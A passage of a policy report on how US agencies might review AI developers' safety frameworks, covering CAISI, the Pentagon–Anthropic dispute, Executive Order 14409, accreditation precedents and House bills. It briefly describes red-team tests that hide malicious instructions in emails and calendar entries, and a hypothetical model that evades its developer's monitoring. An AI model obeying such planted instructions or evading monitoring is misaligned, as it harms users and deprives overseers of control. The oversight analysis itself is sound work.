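The final clause's notice requirements are the closest it comes to framework monitoring. According to Will, the contractor must tell the government within seven days about material changes that weaken a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. Agencies could reasonably use the same deadlines for framework changes and breaches. As written, though, the seven-day notice concerns changes in the product, so a developer that raised a threshold in its framework without changing the model would probably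 not have to notify the agency.

### When the buyer wants fewer limits

An agency that reviews its own supplier has a reason to be lenient, because it already wants the product and a failed review would delay its project. GSA described the goal of its agreement with CAISI as helping agencies "adopt AI faster, more securely, and with greater confidence", but a strict review may slow adoption.

The agency may also want a model with fewer restrictions than the developer thinks safe. GSA's March draft would have licensed AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred them from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that these terms would make AI tools less safe by forcing vendors to remove safeguards, MeriTalk reported. GSA dropped both terms in June. By then, the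 same demand had caused a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models in military operations since 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, reports that Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused on 26 February.

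Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude posed a supply chain risk, although the Pentagon could have let its relationship with Anthropic wind down. The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump barred federal agencies from using the company's tools, and Baker Botts noted that the government also took Anthropic off GSA's Multiple Award Schedule.

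The Pentagon argued that a vendor willing to restrict lawful military uses might also alter the model to block them. A commander who relied on Claude could then find that it failed at a critical moment. Two of the three appeals judges took this concern seriously at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". A buyer cannot easily rule out hidden changes to such a model.

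Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI could not safely handle some uses, and that AI could undermine democratic values as well as defend them. The company said the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic warned the principle affected every contractor whose views the government disliked. The third appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice by the company.

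The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different statutes. A federal judge in California ruled in the summer that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found the department's fear of manipulation reasonable. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

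This dispute was about limits on how a customer may use a model, and nobody was reviewing Anthropic's safety framework. But frameworks commonly rely on models refusing dangerous requests and on developers monitoring use, and a department that objects to such restrictions may treat them as defects in the product. The Pentagon might pass a weak framework from a cooperative supplier or fail a strong one from a supplier it was fighting in court. Under ARI's proposed recusal rule, the Pentagon's reviewers would have had to withdraw from any review of Anthropic once the litigation began.

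Courts might offer little help to a developer that suspects a biased review if the agency cites national security. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime purchasing, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California ruling suggests there is still some limit on open retaliation.

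Civilian agencies can't invoke war as easily, but they also have leverage over vendors. Anex-Ries considered GSA's final clause much better than its first draft, but he told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that it still left "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor.

### One lead agency or many reviewers

There is still a good argument for giving the agency part of the review. It knows how its staff will use the model, which can determine whether a safeguard works. In the coding example, the agency's engineers are best placed to notice that the developer can't monitor sessions in the agency's cloud account. Unlike an outside reviewer, the agency can also invoke the contract's remedies, and its leaders will have to answer to Congress if the purchase goes badly.

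The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this kind of tailoring in its comment on the March draft, *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It urged GSA to keep a small set of common protections and leave requirements for particular uses to individual orders. It also warned that burdensome government-only terms would shrink the pool of suppliers, slow updates and raise prices. That warning also applies to framework reviews, especially if each agency asks for different documents.

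Much of a safety framework doesn't depend on who is buying. For example, a bioweapons threshold that is too high for the Treasury is also too high for the Forest Service. If one agency approved that threshold and another rejected it, at least one would probably be wrong, and nothing in either contract would show which. A developer could also sell to the more lenient agency and cite its approval when selling to others. Separate reviews offer a second chance to catch mistakes, but repeating the work is expensive.

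One lead agency could avoid most of this by reviewing each version of a framework for the whole government. GSA is the obvious candidate because its contract terms can already reach many buyers at once. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that GSA meant its June clause for government-wide contract vehicles. FedRAMP, the federal program for reusing security reviews of cloud services, is a precedent for sharing the results. GSA could check once whether a framework is complete and adequate, then give other agencies its reasons. Each buyer would then check only whether the safeguards worked in its own systems.

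The contracting officer would still have to decide the award, and the solicitation would have to disclose that GSA's finding counted toward that decision. A negative finding that every agency followed could also come close to debarment, the formal exclusion of a company from federal contracts. The government normally has to give a company notice and a chance to respond before debarring it, so GSA would be wise to show developers a draft finding and let them respond before other agencies relied on it.

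A lead agency would make verdicts more consistent but would not necessarily be more independent. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic affected GSA's schedule and then the rest of the government. GSA answers to the same President as the departments it would review for, and it runs the program meant to speed up their use of AI. GSA would also need technical help, since it has already turned to CAISI for methods to test ordinary office tools.

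## Review by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

GSA or any other buyer would naturally look to CAISI for technical help. Its staff have tested frontier models since 2024, often before release. They have much less experience judging what a developer promises to do about the results. The center has also had three leaders since April 2026 and been ordered to stop publishing its reports.

### What CAISI tests

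CAISI can test a closed model only if the developer supplies it. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluation before and after release, and CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Such tests need versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which developers often provide. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

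Few outside bodies have access that good, but NIST describes access only to models and research. It does not mention a right to read a developer's board minutes or interview its security staff, which a compliance reviewer would need.

CAISI has published only some of its evaluations, and the recent ones concern Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. DeepSeek had reported results that matched those of American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found that the model performed more like one from eight months earlier. The testers had committed to their benchmarks in advance, and two used non-public problems, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained the model on them. A framework reviewer needs to check a developer's safety results in the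 same way.

CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covered more than capability. Testers tried to hijack the model by hiding malicious instructions in the emails, documents and calendar entries it was working with. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But when testers had it build working exploits as an agent, without stating a bad purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks. A reviewer who had tried only the openly malicious requests would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

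In July CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) together tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one test, the model attacked a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) treats that single success as a sign that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, once someone gives it a way in. The developer in the coding example might dismiss three successes in ten, but CAISI's testers would probably take them seriously. Their simulated network was much easier to attack than the one in the example, though, because it had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker.

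Scores also depend on how the test is set up. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5-10% lower when testers left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one popular coding benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. A slightly low score does little harm when a buyer is comparing products, but in a safety review it could cause reviewers to miss that a model has crossed a threshold.

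The biology tests measured whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. The results are useful evidence about the model's safeguards, but weak evidence of how much it could help someone build a weapon.

### Has CAISI ever reviewed a framework?

There is no public sign that CAISI has reviewed a developer's safety framework. NIST's list of CAISI news up to June 2026 consists mainly of model evaluations, technical guidance and agreements with other organizations, and includes no such review. The closest item is draft guidance meant to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models, which the center issued when it was the AI Safety Institute. Writing such guidance takes some of the same judgment as reviewing whether a framework is adequate, but CAISI would be starting without a precedent or a federal standard for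 how much risk is acceptable.

CAISI could therefore take on model testing now, and its safeguard tests would help whoever judges whether a contractor's safety framework is adequate. But none of its published work involves the auditing and interviewing that a compliance review needs.

### A small staff and no permanent director

In *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis, the AI policy publication Transformer reported that many observers think CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Transformer compared CAISI's size with that of its UK counterpart but did not give a headcount, so an official who wants to assign reviews to CAISI should ask how many evaluators it has and what other work they would have to put aside. The workload could be heavy, since Anthropic alone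 revised its framework four times between April and July.

The center's leadership has been less stable than its technical work. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head. Transformer reported that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place and an ouster in another. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI, and the center still had no permanent leader in early November.

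CAISI's staff can run benchmarks without a permanent director. Ruling on whether a contractor's safety framework is adequate is harder without one, because someone has to sign the decision and defend it against a company that stands to lose business. An acting director who also runs NIST has little time for that and could leave the post before the dispute ends.

CAISI has also lost much of its freedom to publish. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, administration officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the President's new executive order into effect. Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued in a 30 June letter to two White House officials that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe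 Chinese models. His office published the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Khanna asked on 13 August why officials had blocked the reports.

The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments still came out after the order to stop. Khanna's complaint was partly about their content. He wrote that CAISI no longer published findings on whether Chinese models repeat propaganda, although the administration's own AI plan had called for it to study this. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) had covered censorship, but the DeepSeek V4 Pro report, published in May, a month before the halt, left it out. By November, the center had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

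A buying agency could still receive an unpublished review. But outside researchers could not check it for mistakes, and a developer that failed could not easily tell whether CAISI had held its competitors to the same standard.

### How the UK institute compares

The AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government with more than three times CAISI's staff and, according to Transformer, almost six times its funding. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers and relies on developers to cooperate. But the safety reports from OpenAI on GPT-5.6 and from Anthropic on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found.

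That comparison is suggestive, but it isn't a fair measure of skill, because developers choose what to credit in these reports and some of CAISI's work may be classified. The UK institute's greater influence is easier to see. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from the country's signals intelligence agency. It has also kept publishing, and in July it released its own cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

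CAISI, by contrast, had little say in the most important American decisions of the summer. In June the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, imposed export controls that took Mythos and Fable offline. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer concluded that the outcome depended much more on a contest among people with access to the President than on CAISI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the US government ought to be capable of the same work as the British institute, since the leading laboratories are American.

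CAISI and the UK institute have agreed to share research and testing, as they did with Kimi K3, so CAISI can make up for some of its staff shortage. A US agency would be unwise to rely on that arrangement for its purchasing, because the UK institute has no obligation to the agency and sets its own priorities.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gives the lead role in federal review of frontier models to offices other than CAISI, chiefly the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allowed 60 days to design the process. The table shows who does what. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland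 Security.

| Step | Who acts | Commerce's part |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Consulted, through NIST's director |
| Decide whether a particular model is covered | The NSA's director, who consults the national cyber director, the President's science and technology assistant and CISA's director | None named |
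| Design a voluntary process through which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government early access | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with developers | Consulted, through NIST's director |
| Choose the trusted partners who receive a covered model early | The developer and the government together | None named |

The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. According to Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the President withdrew it over concerns that such a long wait would weaken American laboratories against Chinese ones. Theo Bearman, quoted in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, pointed out that outside evaluators have already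 struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time that companies gave them.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model. That probably doesn't prevent an agency from requiring framework review in a contract, since a developer that failed the review could still sell its model to other buyers. But the order doesn't authorize that requirement either, so the agency would have to rely on its ordinary purchasing powers.

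In practice, it has been hard to tell whether review is voluntary or mandatory. The export controls kept Anthropic's models offline for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before making it widely available. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepted that review before release is reasonable in principle but objected to the White House's plan to keep the new process secret. Without published criteria, a developer can't predict whether its model is covered, and it has no stated way to appeal. Five Democratic senators raised similar concerns on 4 August, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

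An agency would have trouble defending a purchasing decision that rested on a classified score if a losing bidder protested. The contracting officer might not learn the score at all, because the order provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers but does not mention the agencies that buy the models.

### What is left for CAISI beside the NSA

The NSA's benchmark measures cyber capability, which is only one of the five risk areas ARI proposed for frameworks. Bearman argued that the government should also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and a model's ability to speed up AI research. His colleague Joe O'Brien wanted the NSA to include models that companies use internally and never intend to release. Neither change would turn the process into a framework review, because a model's benchmark score doesn't measure its developer's safeguards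 or plans for its next model.

The order therefore leaves CAISI plenty to do. CAISI can test for risks outside cybersecurity, check safeguards, and produce unclassified findings that a contracting officer can put in a file. It is also still the government's main point of contact for companies that want their commercial models tested. Budd argued that the two bodies should work together, with the NSA contributing its cyber expertise and CAISI its ties to the companies and outside researchers.

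The size of CAISI's role is uncertain. Transformer noted in July that CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards, but the order requires only that officials consult NIST's director. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observed that the order leaves unclear which organizations should carry out technical work such as building the benchmark. An agency that wants CAISI's help shouldn't assume that the order obliges CAISI to provide it. A written agreement, like the one GSA signed in March for its testing platform, would be safer.

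### Answering to the White House

CAISI's reporting line became uncertain in the autumn. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

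In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, described a looser arrangement in which officials had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so the exact terms are unknown.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or tone down findings, including those on bioweapons, to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in this role. Other observers think closeness to the President could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

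Being closer to the White House might give CAISI's evidence more weight. CAISI was further from the White House in June, and its technical work had little influence when officials shut down Anthropic's models. Under the executive order, the NSA's director must consult Cairncross before deciding that a model is covered. CAISI staff who report to Cairncross might get their evidence into that decision.

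But a contract reviewer needs a different kind of influence, the ability to fail a company that the White House likes and pass one that it dislikes. Burns's removal suggests that a CAISI director can lose the job over a connection with a company it dislikes. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI finding, but now that reports are no longer published, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did.

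An informal reporting line makes this worse, because there is no written rule on who may overrule the technical staff. A buying agency could partly protect itself by asking for the evaluators' signed findings and a separate written explanation from any official who departs from them. The agency would then have a record that distinguishes the technical judgment from the political one.

### From partner to judge

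CAISI's access depends on developers being willing to cooperate. NIST presents the agreements as a way to share information and bring about voluntary product improvements. A developer that finds a strange result in an unreleased model can show it to CAISI and get expert help at little risk.

That would change if CAISI's verdict decided whether the company could sell to the government. Suppose the developer in the coding example notices during training that its next model sometimes evades the company's monitoring. Today it might report this to CAISI, but if the report could delay a contract, the company's lawyers would probably advise it to finish investigating first. The company might also stop supplying versions with reduced safeguards, the versions most useful to testers and most likely to produce alarming results. Vinh Nguyen, writing with Ferren for the Council on Foreign Relations, said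 of the executive order that the government cannot assess what it cannot see, so early access works only if both sides treat it as real collaboration.

No one has yet tested how developers would react, and they don't cooperate now purely out of goodwill. Ferren expected them to take part in voluntary testing partly to avoid stricter regulation later. De Mooy thought they had probably calculated that resisting the government would be worse for them than complying. If so, CAISI has less of the developers' trust to lose than its agreements suggest.

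Supporters of a stronger CAISI can also reply that legal authority would end its reliance on developers' goodwill. Developers can refuse voluntary requests, and the Congressional Research Service warned that the executive order will leave gaps if major developers decline to join. A statute or contract could require every covered company to supply the same model versions, records and testing time, so companies that now cooperate fully would no longer be at a disadvantage to competitors that share less.

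This reply is convincing for any information the government can list in advance. It is weaker for surprises that engineers mention only to people they trust, since a rule can't easily require a company to volunteer information nobody has asked for. Contracts are also a weaker tool than a statute, because a developer can give up its federal business and keep its records private.

If an agency does use CAISI as a judge, the solicitation should specify what the developer must provide, including a version of its model with reduced safeguards and the full logs of its own tests. It should also state that missing material will count against the offer. Otherwise a company could improve its chances by showing CAISI less.

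### What the 2026 House bills would change

No law defines CAISI's duties or requires companies or other agencies to follow its advice. Two House proposals would strengthen its legal basis, but as Transformer describes them, neither would make CAISI responsible for judging safety frameworks.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, would write the center's existing work into law and modestly increase its funding. That would make it harder for an administration to abolish the center and might help it recruit, but it would not necessarily protect a director from dismissal or stop officials from withholding a report. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should have more authority and move out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or into a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have considered moving the center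 to the Department of Energy, War or State because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety.

The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would go further by moving CAISI out of NIST, keeping it within Commerce, and having it license and oversee the private assessors that examine developers. CAISI would have legal power over the assessors but would still not review each framework itself. Developers would have to hire an assessor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

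Transformer reported in July that the draft's sponsors had not yet introduced it as a bill and were trying to pass parts of it separately. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

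## Review by accredited third parties

The draft Great American AI Act would have private organizations review developers, so the government would not have to employ all the scarce specialists itself. The government would still have to decide which organizations to trust, which is usually done through accreditation. Two federal programs, one for cloud services and one for defense contractors, already rely on vetted outside assessors.

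### How accreditation works

The owner of an accreditation system's rules, usually a government agency or a standards body, sets criteria for the assessors and separate criteria for the companies they examine. Most systems take the assessor criteria from an international standard. ISO/IEC 17020 covers organizations that carry out inspections, ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers bodies that audit how companies manage AI.

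An accreditation body then examines each applicant. In the United States, this body is often a private non-profit, such as A2LA or the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), and must itself meet a standard. Its examiners read the applicant's procedures, check its staff's qualifications and outside interests, and usually watch them carry out an assessment. If the applicant passes, the body accredits it for a stated scope. A contracting officer should read that scope closely, because accreditation to test network security doesn't show that a firm can judge a bioweapons threshold.

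After accrediting an assessor, the accreditation body monitors it, typically through yearly checks, a full reassessment every few years and a process for complaints. If the assessor's work falls below standard, the body can narrow, suspend or withdraw the accreditation. Buyers who relied on the assessor's earlier reports then have to decide whether to have that work redone.

Accrediting an assessor is different from certifying a developer. For example, ANAB accredited Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Schellman then certified Anthropic, which announced the certificate in January 2025. ANAB vouched for Schellman's competence but did not examine Anthropic. Schellman found that Anthropic's management system met the standard, but the standard does not specify how dangerous a model may become before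 the developer has to act.

The same gap would affect any accreditation for framework reviews. In the coding example, an accredited assessor could confirm that the developer had moved its weights to isolated servers. But the assessor would need a standard for acceptable risk to judge whether a threshold of 50 computers is low enough, and an accreditation body can only check how well assessors apply an existing standard. The government could therefore accredit assessors for completeness and compliance reviews sooner than for adequacy reviews.

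### FedRAMP: an assessor reports and an agency decides

Under FedRAMP, a cloud provider hires an assessor, which tests the provider's security controls against a federal list and writes a report. A2LA accredits the assessors under ISO/IEC 17020 and additional federal requirements, and the FedRAMP office at GSA decides whether to recognize them. An official at an agency that wants the service then reads the report and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can reuse the result, and a 2022 statute requires them to presume it adequate.

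The assessor supplies evidence, and a government official makes the decision. If an assessor does poor work, FedRAMP can require it to improve or can withdraw its recognition.

FedRAMP has had about 40 recognized assessors in recent years, and its public marketplace lists the current ones. That number has generally been enough because the program is small. Agencies had authorized roughly 350 cloud services by late 2024, 13 years after the program began. Providers waited longer for an agency to sponsor them and for government staff to review their documents than they did for an assessor. Private assessors would not prevent similar delays in framework reviews if every report had to pass through a small federal office.

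The quality of the reports has been uneven. In 2019, GAO examined selected cloud systems at four agencies and found that security assessment reports did not always summarize the results of the control tests. Without those results, an official can't easily tell a careful assessment from a careless one. This would be a bigger problem for AI frameworks. Missing results are easy to spot in a cloud assessment because the assessor works through a list of written controls, more than 300 for a typical service, but framework reviewers have no such list.

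### CMMC: the assessor's verdict decides

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to address the failures of self-attestation. A contractor that handles sensitive but unclassified information may need a Level 2 certificate, which covers 110 security requirements. The contractor hires an assessment firm, which itself issues the three-year certificate. The contracting officer only has to look up the contractor's status in a department database.

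This makes the officer's job much easier than under FedRAMP, but it lets private firms decide who can compete for a contract. The department can delegate this decision because its requirements are specific. A contractor that meets at least 80% of the possible score can receive a conditional certificate and fix the remaining, less serious gaps within 180 days. An assessor could not score a safety framework this way, because one badly chosen threshold might matter more than everything else in the document.

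A private non-profit called the Cyber AB authorizes and accredits the assessment firms. The department's own cybersecurity assessors first check each firm's security, and they alone conduct the most sensitive contractor assessments, at Level 3. A firm can start work once it is authorized, and it then has 27 months to meet ISO/IEC 17020 in full. This helped the department get started, but some of the first certificates come from firms that have not yet fully demonstrated their competence.

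A shortage of assessment firms has been a serious problem. The department estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside Level 2 assessment. About 80 firms were authorized to do them in autumn 2025, so on a three-year cycle each would have to complete more than 300 a year. The number of firms has been growing, and the Cyber AB's marketplace lists the current count. The department announced the program in 2019, and the phase that makes outside assessment a routine condition of contract award is scheduled to begin in November 2026.

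In January 2025, the department's inspector general found that the department had not effectively carried out its process for authorizing assessment firms. Five years earlier, the accreditation body had offered companies "partner" packages costing up to $500,000, then withdrew them after critics said it was selling influence. Its chairman left soon afterward. The government would also have to supervise whoever accredits AI assessors.

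Framework reviews would need far fewer assessors than the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), because only a handful of companies train frontier models. A few excellent teams might be enough. But CMMC took seven years to reach its main phase even with a fixed checklist and a large cybersecurity profession to recruit from, and AI safety has neither.

### Assessors under the House bills

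Two House proposals would create a licensing system for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Licensing serves the same purpose as accreditation, except that a government office itself decides which organizations qualify.

The Great American AI Act draft came first, in June 2026, and would have CAISI run the licensing. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the bill would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees and pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The summary does not specify how often reviews would occur.

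In July, much of this system was moved from the draft into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill treats compliance and adequacy differently and gives the licensing power to a new official instead of CAISI.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses assessors | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
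| Compliance review | By a licensed IVO | Every year, by a competent third party that needs no license |
| Adequacy review | By a licensed IVO | By a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |
| Developers covered | Those with more than $500 million in revenue | Compliance: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years. Adequacy: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
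| Assessor's access | "Sufficient access to company materials" | The unredacted records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work |
| Fines for developers | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation, for each day it continues |

#### Two kinds of assessor

Under the FRONTIER Act, a compliance auditor would need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. No official would check this in advance, but the audit report would have to name the staff involved, describe the method and explain any material departure from the framework.

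An IVO would face much closer scrutiny. It would submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the IVO was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the license if the IVO seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete.

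An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule would give assessors a strong reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by filling reports with minor warnings, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

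#### What the IVO would judge

The bill treats risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise in one of the ways the bill specifies, such as help with weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or a model evading control.

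This would give federal law a standard it now lacks, but a private firm would have to weigh a model's benefits to society against a small chance of disaster. Two competent assessors could agree on every technical fact in the coding example and still disagree about how much risk a good coding tool justifies. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, which could narrow the disagreement. Without detailed rules, IVOs would make the kind of policy decision that ARI wants the government to keep.

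The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". An IVO could therefore approve a framework without considering what might go wrong when an agency lawfully uses the model, so the agency would still have to examine its own uses.

#### What would follow a bad report

The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see it first and press for changes. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. If the IVO determined that new information undermined an earlier finding, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report. It would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

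The Secretary could then suspend or restrict work on the model, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. Without such an emergency, the bill requires the developer to respond to recommendations but doesn't clearly require it to adopt them, although the Under Secretary's regulations could go further.

Both proposals would give assessors immunity from claims over harm caused by models they had reviewed. Without it, most firms might decline the work, because one missed danger could bankrupt them. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. It also forbids IVOs from knowingly misleading the government but sets no fine, so the main penalty is losing their license. The threat of revocation is weak if the government can't do without the assessor.

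#### What it would mean for a federal buyer

Neither proposal mentions reviews as a condition of federal contracts. If the FRONTIER Act passed, an agency could ask for the IVO's report instead of commissioning its own review. The bill would give unredacted reports to the Under Secretary and, on request, the Attorney General, but not to the agencies that buy models, so an agency that wanted more than the public version would have to require it in the contract.

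The bill makes the Secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal department to restrict or set conditions on a model's deployment because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer might argue that this also prevents contracting officers from suspending a contract for the same reason. An agency would have a good reply, since declining to use a product is different from controlling its release, but Congress could settle the matter with an explicit exception for purchasing.

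#### Status of the bill

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the bill on 23 July. Members of both parties joined Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as H.R. 9925 and showed it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

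If the bill lapses in January, reviews would not start soon even if a new version passed quickly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first suitable one was licensed. If a bill became law in January 2027, they might not need an IVO until the second half of 2028, and they would never have to hire one if no organization qualified.

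States may act sooner. Illinois' SB 315, for example, includes a yearly compliance audit. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, including third-party audits, and would probably override the Illinois requirement. States could still set conditions for their own AI purchases.

### The White House accord

Developers have promised to hire outside auditors without a statute requiring them to. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The White House now lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell AI services to federal agencies, did not sign.

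*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team, and then an independent external auditor or evaluator, should check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

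The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met administration officials. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committee meet by then.

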